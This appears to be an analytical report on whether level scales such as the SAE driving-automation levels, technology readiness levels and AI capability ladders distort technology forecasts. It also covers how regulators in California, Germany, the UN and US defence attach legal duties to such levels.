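Most of the error in forecasts of self-driving cars would probably have occurred without the SAE levels. People who forecast technologies that have no level scale also get most of their dates wrong, and long before SAE published its standard, engineers expected automated highways within ten years. Levels could plausibly make forecasts worse in several ways, but hardly anyone has measured whether they do.

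### How often do technology forecasts come true?

Three studies give a rough idea of the normal error rate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) began as a project for the US Department of Defense and scored about 300 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same method to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020.

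| Study | Forecasts scored | What counts as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | The event happens close to the forecast date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 | The same, or within the range of dates the forecaster gave | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | The technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% average score |

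"Close" means within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 is close if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, and a miss if it happens earlier or later. Kott and Perconti used no such window. They counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any developed country had a qualified system (TRL 8), a product on sale or equipment in experimental use.

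These rules probably account for much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent. In 2016, Steven Shladover forecast Level 4 automation within a decade. Under Kott and Perconti's rules, that forecast is a hit if driverless taxis count. Under the 30 percent rule it is a miss, because the taxis arrived in 2020, before the window opens in 2023.

The same rule allows a rough comparison with the carmakers. Of the ten company predictions from Google, Intel, Tesla and others, four came true by their deadlines. Only Intel's and Continental's fall within the 30 percent window, because Waymo's first driverless taxis arrived too early for the other two to count. Two out of ten is worse than the 38 percent that Fye and colleagues found over similar periods. But if each prediction had an independent 38 percent chance, a set of ten would produce two hits or fewer about one time in five. The carmakers may have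 been worse than other forecasters, but ten predictions are too few to establish that.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters did better with computing, robotics and autonomous systems than with other kinds of technology, so the field that includes self-driving cars doesn't have an unusually bad forecasting record.

### Does the method or the distance matter?

Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes, and only the forecasting method and the number of years ahead had a statistically significant effect. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a 2012 extension to 1,055 verified forecasts supported both findings. The analysts still couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

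Mullins found no further decline in hit rates beyond ten years. They were 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. But her scoring rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts, with a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an 18-year window for a thirty-year one, so errors could triple in size without lowering the hit rate.

The differences between methods are larger. In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 percent of the time and expert opinion 16 percent, while she estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and some of its predictions were peculiar. For example, it forecast a lightweight, rocket-type infantry weapon for 1984, although soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942. Success rates also varied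 widely among the three documents that used numerical trends, from 20 percent for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68 percent for a NASA report on space. The differences Mullins found may therefore reflect the quality of particular reports as much as that of the methods.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it. One reason was that she treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which suits "a robot will do this by 1990" better than "the population will be 6.35 billion in 2000". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Open Philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser also rejected the random-guess baselines in both her study and the one by Fye and colleagues. Forecasters can score well by choosing easy questions, and he was not convinced that either baseline accounted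 for that.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were better at predicting when. Many forecasts of driverless taxis fit the finding about experts, since people in the industry correctly expected the product but often gave the wrong year.

Neither Fye and colleagues nor Mullins found a general tendency to predict events too early, but they could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened. This may explain why their findings seem to conflict with the record on self-driving cars. In Mullins's main analysis, 187 of the 423 forecasts had no timing error. Among expert forecasts, the 19 events that occurred came six years sooner than predicted on average, while the other 39 had not occurred. Some of the forecasts without a timing error didn't predict when something would happen, such as a forecast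 that a share would stay the same. But if someone forecast that a machine would exist by 1990 and it still doesn't, the forecast was too optimistic, and the average timing error doesn't include it.

### What a measured trend can do

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested six simple forecasting rules on the cost histories of 62 technologies, fitting each rule to earlier years and using it to forecast later ones. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, was the most accurate. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

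A forecaster who uses the second rule can also estimate how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Suppose the logarithm of cost falls by μ a year on average, with random yearly variation of standard deviation σ, and the forecaster estimates μ from m past years. Over the next τ years, two errors build up. The random variation contributes σ²τ to the variance. Any mistake in the estimated trend repeats every year and contributes σ²τ²/m. The typical error is therefore:

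error in log cost = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

Dividing this by μ gives the approximate error in years. The table assumes ten years of past data and random variation of 10 percent a year. All percentages are on the logarithmic scale.

| Years ahead | Cost wrong by a factor of | Date wrong if cost falls 10% a year | Date wrong if cost falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.5 years | 1.1 years |
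| 20 | 2.2 | 7.7 years | 1.9 years |

Real errors tend to be larger, because one unusual year often follows another. But the table shows that a setback of a given size delays a technology less if it improves quickly and steadily, which makes its dates easier to predict.

This may explain why forecasts about computers do well. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright reported that a panel judged fewer than half of 100 forecasts made in 1967 to be good and timely. About 80 percent of those about computing and communications were correct. Albright suggested that falling costs and rising capabilities were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar split. Forecasts averaged 0.87 for technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

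A trend can also break, as it did when chip clock speeds stopped rising. Trend forecasts can also underestimate progress, the opposite of the carmakers' error. In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared past forecasts by experts and trend models of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. The models came closer and gave more realistic ranges, but nearly all the forecasts from both groups underestimated how far costs would fall.

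The steps of a level scale have no defined size, so forecasters who track levels instead of a measured quantity can't use extrapolation, the method with the best record on timing. This is the strongest reason to expect levels to make forecasts worse. However, the SAE standard doesn't stop anyone from measuring something else. For example, California required companies testing self-driving cars there to report how often a driver took over from the software, although the companies counted in different ways and chose their own roads.

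### How levels could mislead people

Critics of the SAE levels most often object that the numbers make progress look like a series of steps. Agrawal and colleagues cite Hopkins and Schwanen (2021) for the concern that levels create a "linear expectation" of innovation. Stayton and Stilgoe argued in 2020 that the scale encourages people to picture steady progress towards full autonomy and to overlook the roads and people that every automated car depends on.

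The forecasts that Agrawal and colleagues collected don't show people assuming equal steps between levels. The median forecast was five years for Level 3, five for Level 4 and 13 for Level 5, whereas equal steps would put Level 4 at nine. These medians come from only 18 forecasts, and the public may read the level numbers differently than researchers do.

People can also misread a low level as the share of the work completed, as if a Level 2 car were two-fifths of the way to Level 5. The larger overruns of NASA programmes that started at low TRLs are consistent with managers making this mistake, but the managers may have been optimistic for reasons unrelated to the level.

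Surveys have come closer to testing the effect of product names than the effect of levels. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave about 2,000 American drivers only the names of five Level 2 driver-assistance systems and asked what they thought they could safely do with each. For "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 percent for any other name. A label can clearly change what people think a car does today, but the drivers didn't see level numbers or predict any dates.

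Another possible distortion is that people count a demonstration in easy conditions as the arrival of a whole level. There is at least anecdotal evidence of this. One journalist said Ford was keeping its promise when its Miami cars still had safety drivers. Giving a shuttle in a fenced area and a city taxi the same level number makes this mistake easier, but people can also make it without levels. Kott and Perconti gave full credit for experimental use when scoring forecasts that mostly had no levels.

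Finally, companies may gain by announcing the next number, because investors and customers can see that 4 is higher than 3. This claim rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Carmakers do advertise being first to a level, as Audi did with Level 3. But General Motors has rejected the Level 3 label for its planned system, and others have invented "Level 2++" instead of claiming a higher official level. Companies can also make early promises without a number, and "fully autonomous" probably impresses more people than "Level 4".

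### Forecasts from before the levels

The SAE levels date from January 2014, so older forecasts can show whether people were already too optimistic. Agrawal and colleagues found six forecasts of automated highways, dating from 1967 to 1997. The table compares them with later forecasts for automated cars, using the earliest date each source gave, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| | Automated highways, 1967–1997 | Automated cars, 2014–2022 |
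|---|---|---|
| Technology ready | 3–10 years, median 7.5 (4) | 3–11 years, median 5.5 (8) |
| Commercially available | 24 and 35 years (2) | 0–35 years, median 6 (27) |

Decades before the levels were published, forecasters already expected the technology within ten years. The difference between 7.5 and 5.5 years means little with such small samples. It may even be reversed, because the individual dates that Agrawal and colleagues list for the four highway forecasts give a median of 4.5 years, not 7.5.

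These were only the optimistic dates. The latest dates for highway technology ranged from four to 25 years ahead, so some forecasters admitted a good deal of uncertainty. Whether the forecasts were wrong also depends on what "ready" meant. Engineers drove automated cars on a San Diego highway in August 1997, within the 1990–2000 range one team had given in 1981. If "ready" meant a system the public could use, all four forecasts failed.

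The predicted wait for commercially available self-driving cars became much shorter after the levels appeared. The levels may have contributed, but the technology had changed too, and by 2010 Google was testing cars on ordinary roads. Some short forecasts also came before the levels. In 2012, before SAE published its standard and a year before the American road-safety regulator published its own five-level scale, Google predicted that self-driving cars would be on sale within about four years.

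Jameson Wetmore, a technology researcher whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, observed that people said in the 1960s, the 1980s and the late 1990s that self-driving cars were 20 years away.

### Other reasons for optimism

Commercial interest probably helps explain why companies forecast shorter timelines than published research did. Both groups used the same levels, so the levels can't easily explain the difference. But many of the researchers had nothing to sell, and they also expected self-driving cars too soon.

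Companies may also have believed their own dates. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students in 1994 when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, about 64 percent longer, although they had no investors to impress. The fallacy could help to explain why Tesla kept setting dates a year or two away, but it doesn't explain the outsiders' forecasts, because people are less prone to it when they judge somebody else's project.

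Rare hard cases could mislead both groups. Suppose (the figures are invented) that engineers need two years for each tenfold reduction in failures:

1. The car starts with one serious failure every 10 miles.
2. After four years it has one every 1,000 miles, which is enough for an impressive demonstration.
3. It needs another six years to reach one every million miles.

Someone who watches the demonstration may think the work is nearly finished when 60 percent of the time remains. Testing also takes longer as the required failure rate falls. To be 95 percent confident that a car fails less than once in a million miles, a company has to drive about three million miles without a failure.

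Of these causes, rare hard cases best fit the whole record. They can explain why people both with and without a commercial interest made mistakes. They can also explain the long gap between taxis in chosen districts, where a company can avoid many of the hard cases, and private cars that work everywhere. Transistor density had no close equivalent, and its forecasts were good. The levels didn't create this problem, but they may have made it harder to see, since the demonstration and the finished product can both be "Level 4".

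### The case for levels

Levels can also improve forecasts by making people state what they mean. Muehlhauser gives examples of forecasts that lacked agreed definitions. One from 1964 was for a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" meant thousands, millions or billions of people. Another was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or many ordinary ones.

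Kott and Perconti found it fairly easy to judge whether a technology had reached TRL 8, and recommended scoring forecasts by readiness. They considered readiness more objective than adoption, which also depends on markets and, for weapons, on whether there is a war. Their experience supports using levels to score forecasts, but it doesn't show that levels help anyone predict when a technology will reach them.

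The SAE levels offer a similar benefit, as long as the forecaster also names the operational design domain. This makes it harder to compare forecasts with and without levels. A vague promise may never be scored, so forecasts with levels could have more recorded failures simply because they were clear enough to check.

### An experiment that could settle it

Muehlhauser points out that past forecasts rarely show why one method did better than another, because nobody assigned the methods at random. An experiment on levels could do that:

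1. Researchers prepare a file about a real but little-known automated system, with its test results, failure rate and operating conditions.
2. They randomly give each participant one of three versions. One includes a numbered level scale, another has the same categories under unnumbered names, and the third only describes what the system and the human do.
3. Everybody answers the same question, such as when the public will be able to ride in the system in five named cities with nobody ready to take over.
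4. Each participant gives an early date, a middle date and a late date, with a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that the event will have happened by then.

The first group's middle dates will be earlier if numbers make people expect faster progress, and its ranges will be narrower if numbers create false confidence. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the numbers, while comparing the last two shows the effect of the categories alone. Participants should also say what evidence would settle a forecast written in their version's terms. More agreement about that evidence in the groups with categories would support the case for levels.

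The researchers could see any shift in the dates immediately, but they would have to wait to learn which group was more accurate. If individual forecasts typically vary by a factor of a little over two, the researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real 20 percent difference in the predicted waiting time.

No experiment of this kind seems to exist. It also couldn't test whether companies gain by announcing the next level, because the participants would have nothing to sell. An easier first step would be to check which of the 43 sources in the Agrawal review, and which of the company statements, originally used a level number. The published tables don't show this, because the reviewers filled in missing levels themselves.

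## What happens when the law attaches duties to a level?

When a law attaches duties to a level, companies have a reason to place their products just below it. This is fairly easy with the SAE levels, because a car's level depends partly on what its maker intends. Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are harder to dispute because they depend on tests, but US defence programmes have still gone ahead with technology less mature than official policy called for.

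A trigger is the observable fact that brings a legal duty into force. A speed limit has a good trigger, because a camera can measure a car's speed. California requires a permit to test an "autonomous vehicle" on public roads, and both Uber and Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the cars in question weren't autonomous.

### Uber's 16 cars

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee at the wheel who could take over. In a letter dated 14 December, the DMV told Uber to stop and apply for a permit. Twenty other companies, including Google, Tesla and Ford, already had permits covering 130 test cars, according to Fortune (2016).

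California law counted a vehicle as autonomous if it had the "capability" of driving with nobody actively controlling or monitoring it. Uber argued that its cars fell outside this definition because they needed a person to monitor them. The company compared its technology to driver assistance already on sale (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*).

On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. It said it had issued the registrations improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber stopped the trial, so no court had to decide what "capability" meant.

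Uber's reading was grammatically defensible, but it would have made the testing permit almost pointless. Companies put safety drivers in test cars because they don't yet trust the cars to drive alone. If "capability" meant being able to drive safely without monitoring, most of the 130 cars with permits wouldn't have needed permits either. California later removed the ambiguity. Under the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*, having an employee monitor the car doesn't affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle.

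Uber sent its cars to Arizona, which required no permit to test self-driving cars, and got a California permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. A permit might not have prevented the crash, but the crash showed that having a person in the driver's seat doesn't make a test car equivalent to an ordinary car.

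### What Tesla told the regulator

In October 2020 Tesla began giving some employees and customers a trial version of "Full Self-Driving", which could steer through city streets. The DMV's chief counsel reminded the company that it had no permit to deploy autonomous features.

Tesla answered that the feature was Level 2. In a letter that November, it said the software couldn't recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and several other hazards, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a second letter, in December, Tesla said it didn't expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task, so the final release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature". It said features at Level 3 and above would go through a separate development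 process.

A month later, Elon Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. The DMV asked Tesla's engineers about this in March 2021. "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," an official wrote in a memo afterwards, referring to CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) quotes the memo.

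The lawyers' letter to the DMV was the better forecast, since Tesla's customers still have a Level 2 system. But Tesla had reason to give its regulator a low level, because a higher one would have brought permits and reporting duties. It also had reason to claim a high level in public, since a promise of autonomy helped to sell cars.

### How similar software can have different levels

Because a J3016 level reflects design intent, the same software can fall on either side of a legal line. Suppose two cars run identical software that can steer, brake and turn at junctions:

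| | Company's test car | Customer's car |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | To drive without supervision | To assist a driver who stays in charge |
| Person at the wheel | Trained employee, watching the road | Owner, watching the road |
| SAE level | 4 | 2 |
| Californian testing permit | Needed | Not needed |

However much its software improves, a Level 2 system becomes a Level 4 one only when the manufacturer decides that it no longer needs a driver and accepts the consequences. A legal duty attached to Level 4 therefore begins with that decision, which may come before or after the software is good enough.

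William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to this result. Their paper, *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), argued that Tesla's trial software belonged at Level 3 or 4, which would bring it under California's rules for autonomous vehicles. Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy (2021), uses the term "Level 2 loophole" for the practice of testing autonomous cars under a lower label. The blog also points out that J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard, so regulators are using it for a purpose it was not meant to serve.

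Tesla's list of hazards that the software couldn't handle is a weak argument for classifying the system as Level 2. It shows that the system was unfinished, but J3016 classes an unfinished Level 4 prototype as Level 4. Tesla's claim that it didn't intend this feature to take over the whole driving task is more relevant, because Level 2 was correct if the claim was true. But Musk's statements suggested that Tesla did intend this, and outsiders had no test to determine whether the company's claim or his statements reflected the design intent.

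A trigger based only on what the software can do would also be flawed, because it wouldn't account for the safeguard of a driver who watches the road. A good lane-keeping system shouldn't need a robotaxi permit merely because it might be able to drive unsupervised.

Widen and Koopman (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, proposed separating test platforms from production vehicles instead. The blog suggests regulating test platforms under J3018, SAE's guidance on testing automated cars on public roads. The stricter rules would then apply where the public is exposed to unfinished software, whatever its level. But this distinction would be hard to apply to a company that keeps updating cars after it sells them. Tesla has since replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the name of its Full Self-Driving software, which doesn't show whether testing has ended.

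### California's rules in late 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that partly address these objections. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, an autonomous vehicle is one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. The DMV can judge this from any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media, so a manufacturer can no longer settle the question with a private letter.

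The new definition still leaves a gap, because another sentence in it requires the vehicle to be "capable" of driving without a person's control or monitoring and doesn't mention design goals. Tesla now promises its customers unsupervised driving by the middle of 2027, so those customers' cars could meet the design-goal test but fail the one for present capability.

The DMV would also find it awkward to call those cars autonomous, because in December 2025 it decided that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It argued that the cars couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and "cannot now" (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing by February 2026 and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

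Tesla argued in 2023 that the DMV had known about the names for years and implicitly approved them. It sued in February 2026 to overturn the decision. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes its argument that nobody could buy the features without seeing clear statements that these features didn't make the car autonomous. In October, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

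For companies that accept that their vehicles are autonomous, the level is only the start. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. The company tests with a safety driver, for at least 50,000 miles with cars or 500,000 with heavy trucks.
2. It tests without a driver for the same distance.
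3. It applies to offer a commercial service.

The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Its driverless testing permit covers an operational design domain as well as a level. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists the changes that need new approval, including a different SAE level, a new type of road, a new area, and an increase of more than 15 mph in maximum speed.

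The DMV can also act on how the cars behave. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard" when it barred Waymo from freeways in November. Such a hazard exists when continued operation is substantially likely to cause severe injury before an investigation can finish. Waymo's cars were at Level 4 before and after the ban, so a rule based only on levels would have missed the problem.

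Under the same revision, California stopped collecting reports of every time a test car leaves autonomous mode, because many of these events were routine or precautionary. The reports had been widely used to compare companies. Companies testing with safety drivers instead report system failures that made the driver take over. This should give a clearer picture of safety, but it breaks the data series that forecasters could have used to track progress.

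The rules also opened California to driverless heavy trucks. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

### Rules written for the next level

California's permits mostly regulate vehicles that companies have already built. Germany and the United Nations body that sets common vehicle standards wrote rules for a level of automation before any vehicles at that level were on sale.

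Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in June 2017 to let a driver look away while an automated system drives. The driver still has to stay alert enough to take over when the system signals, or when it's obvious the system can no longer handle the driving. But the act covered only systems that met international vehicle rules or had European approval. UN Regulation 157, which supplied those rules for Level 3 lane keeping, came into force in January 2021. It limited the system to 60 km/h and to roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

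| Rule | In force | What it provided for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| German act of 2017 | June 2017 | Drivers who may look away but must return | Mercedes offered this in 2022 and BMW in 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 | January 2021 | Level 3 lane keeping up to 60 km/h | Both systems launched in Germany with that limit |
| Amendment to Regulation 157 | January 2023 | Up to 130 km/h, with lane changes | Mercedes reached 95 km/h in 2025 |
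| German act of 2021 | July 2021 | Driverless vehicles in approved areas, with remote supervision | An early approval, in 2022, was for parking at Stuttgart airport |
| UN Regulation 171 | September 2024 | Assistance systems that the driver supervises | Level 2 systems were already common |

Regulation 157 exactly matched the first products from two German carmakers, largely because they built to its limits. The match is therefore weak evidence of foresight, as a chip roadmap's accurate predictions are for the same reason. The regulators correctly anticipated what carmakers could build, but not whether customers would want it, and both companies have since dropped Level 3.

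The German act of 2021 was a better guide to the form driverless vehicles would take. It provided for approved operating areas and a remote human supervisor who could authorise a manoeuvre or shut the vehicle down, much as robotaxi companies work today. But the drafters had an example to copy, because Waymo was already running such a service in Phoenix.

Hands-free Level 2 driving spread much more widely than Level 3, and the international rules for it came after those for Level 3. Anyone preparing for the levels in numerical order would have expected work on Level 2 to be finished by 2021.

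The newest UN rules depend less on predicting the next product. In January 2026, a working party agreed a draft that covers automated driving systems in general, rather than a named function such as lane keeping. Manufacturers would need a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale. These duties could apply to a taxi or a private car without a new regulation for each. However, approval would depend more on the assessor's judgement of the safety case than it does with a rule such as a 60 km/h limit, which an inspector can check quickly.

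### Crash reports on both sides of the line

US federal crash-reporting rules avoid most of the argument about levels by covering Level 2 driver assistance as well as automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving either kind of system, so Tesla can't avoid this duty by calling its software Level 2. A crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

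The level still affects how much a company has to report, because minor crashes have to be reported only at Level 3 and above. A disagreement about the level doesn't affect whether the company has to report a death. The reports don't include miles driven, so they can't by themselves show which systems crash more often.

NHTSA can also investigate defects in systems below Level 3. In an inquiry opened in 2024, it described Full Self-Driving as a "partial automation system" and examined every version on American roads.

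California relies on the federal reporting order for crashes of autonomous vehicles. If the federal government withdraws the order, the state will keep applying the June 2025 version, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. That provision is in the rules for autonomous vehicles, so it probably wouldn't preserve the reports on Level 2 cars.

A reporting duty can cover both groups because complying takes little work. Requiring 50,000 miles of supervised testing before anyone sold a lane-keeping system would be much harder to justify, so a permit requirement needs to apply to fewer systems.

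### Readiness levels as a gate for weapons

A major American weapon programme enters full development at a decision called Milestone B. *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs* (Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Department of Defense requires a programme's technologies to have worked in a relevant environment by then, which corresponds to TRL 6. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has long recommended TRL 7, a prototype working in its operational environment.

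Lowering the required level by one can greatly change how many technologies qualify. The Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, drones and sensors, entered development in 2003. Nearly five years later, the GAO found that only two of its 44 critical technologies had reached the maturity the GAO recommended for the start of development. About 32 of them (73 percent) met the Army's standard, which was one level lower. The Department of Defense cancelled the programme in 2009.

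Future Combat Systems also shows that a gate works only if people enforce it. Defence policy in 2003 already called for demonstration in a relevant environment, but the Army went ahead without that demonstration. This was not unusual. The GAO reported in 2005 that, by its own stricter test, only 15 percent of the programmes it had assessed began development with all their technologies mature.

In 2006 Congress wrote the weaker standard, demonstration in a relevant environment, into law. A senior official had to certify that a programme met it, or waive the requirement on national security grounds and explain the waiver to Congress. Congress could therefore see the exceptions, but an immature programme could still proceed with a waiver.

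Some evidence suggests that the gate reduces delay. Ritschel and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Katz and others, which found that weapon systems at TRL 7 or above at Milestone B were less likely to fall behind schedule during full development. The study found no such relationship with cost.

Ritschel and colleagues studied the laboratory work that comes before Milestone B. Of 165 Air Force research programmes, only 43 were complete and well documented enough to use. Programmes with mature technologies were less likely to run late but more likely to have above-average cost growth. They suggest that managers put more money into a technology that is advancing. If so, some of the expense of meeting the gate falls on earlier budgets, which a study of weapon programmes wouldn't cover.

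That result calls for caution because the team tested many pairs of variables. In one set of 19 tests, they counted any result significant at the 10 percent level, so about two would pass by chance even if none of the variables were related. They acknowledged the problem and studied only the most significant results in detail.

It is harder to establish whether programmes inflate their ratings to pass. Olechowski and colleagues heard in interviews that supporters of a technology may rate it generously, but no public study seems to compare the TRLs programmes claimed at Milestone B with the ratings independent engineers would have given.

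A TRL at least refers to a past test, and an outsider can ask for evidence of it. The dispute is then about whether the test environment was "relevant". For example, a sensor for a fighter jet might have flown on a slow transport aircraft, without the heat and vibration it will face in service. Reviewers can argue about that from the evidence, whereas only the manufacturer knows the design intent.

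### Why lawmakers use levels anyway

Levels let lawmakers use terms that engineers, insurers and courts already share. The DMV chose J3016 for its definitions because it is the leading standard and California's vehicle code already refers to it. A measured failure rate would test safety more directly, but companies often don't have one when they first need permission, because establishing a low rate takes millions of miles of driving.

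Levels also help decide who is responsible. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road and can be at fault for not doing so. Germany's 2017 act gave Level 3 drivers a right to look away, so a court can't treat looking away alone as negligence. The act also doubled the cap on the owner's no-fault liability for damage caused by an automated system, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. Victims could claim from the owner's insurer without proving a fault in the software.

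Finally, lawmakers can write a level into law before anyone sells the product, which is also the attraction of capability thresholds for AI. Mercedes could design Drive Pilot knowing what the German authorities would require, while Audi had a car in 2017 and no way to get its system approved. Writing a rule early does little harm if the product never sells, as happened with Level 3. It does more harm when the rule leaves out a product that does sell, because people may then use that product on public roads for years before the rules cover it.

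## How have AI capability ladders fared as forecasts?

A capability ladder ranks AI systems in levels by what they can do or how independently they act. The main ladders contain no dates. The capabilities on OpenAI's ladder, the best known, have so far arrived in roughly the order it lists. Companies and forecasters have added dates, and many were wrong, usually because AI passed tests sooner than people expected, whereas the carmakers' dates were mostly too early.

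### Four ladders

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels.

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with innovations |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

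OpenAI told staff that it was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. This was the only hint of timing, and it was a good one, because two months later OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

Google DeepMind's ladder came earlier. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues set out to define progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They used three separate axes:

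- Performance runs from no AI through "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the top 10 percent) and "virtuoso" (the top 1 percent) to "superhuman" (better than everyone).
- Generality is either narrow or general. To count as general at some level, a system has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of tasks.
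- Autonomy runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent.

Morris and colleagues modelled their ladder on the SAE levels of driving automation and hoped it would be useful in the same way. Their ladder improves on the SAE levels because its measure of generality partly describes the range of tasks a system can handle, much as a car's operational design domain describes the conditions in which it can drive itself. They gave no dates and warned that progress from level to level might be uneven.

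Two ladders from 2025 deal with agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank an agent by the role left to its user: operator at Level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy from none to full, as SAE does. Autonomy is one of their four dimensions, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so each agent has a profile instead of a single number.

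Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, much as an SAE level depends on the manufacturer's intent. They describe one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, handling the same request at different levels of autonomy. A weak agent can also work at a high level if its task is simple. A company could therefore release a Level 5 agent at any time, so the release date would be weak evidence of technical progress.

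A forecast of "Level 3 AI by 2027" would be too ambiguous to test unless it named the ladder. Level 3 is an agent on OpenAI's ladder, an expert on one axis of DeepMind's and a collaborator on another, and a system whose user acts as a consultant on Feng and colleagues'. Even "agent" is ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI's definition requires a system to accomplish tasks independently, whereas Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own process and tools. A system that directs its own work but fails to accomplish the task would meet only Anthropic's definition.

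### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set dates for two research goals but not for its five levels. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. He also wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" at this.

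On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim on stage later that month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *We now have an AI research intern*.

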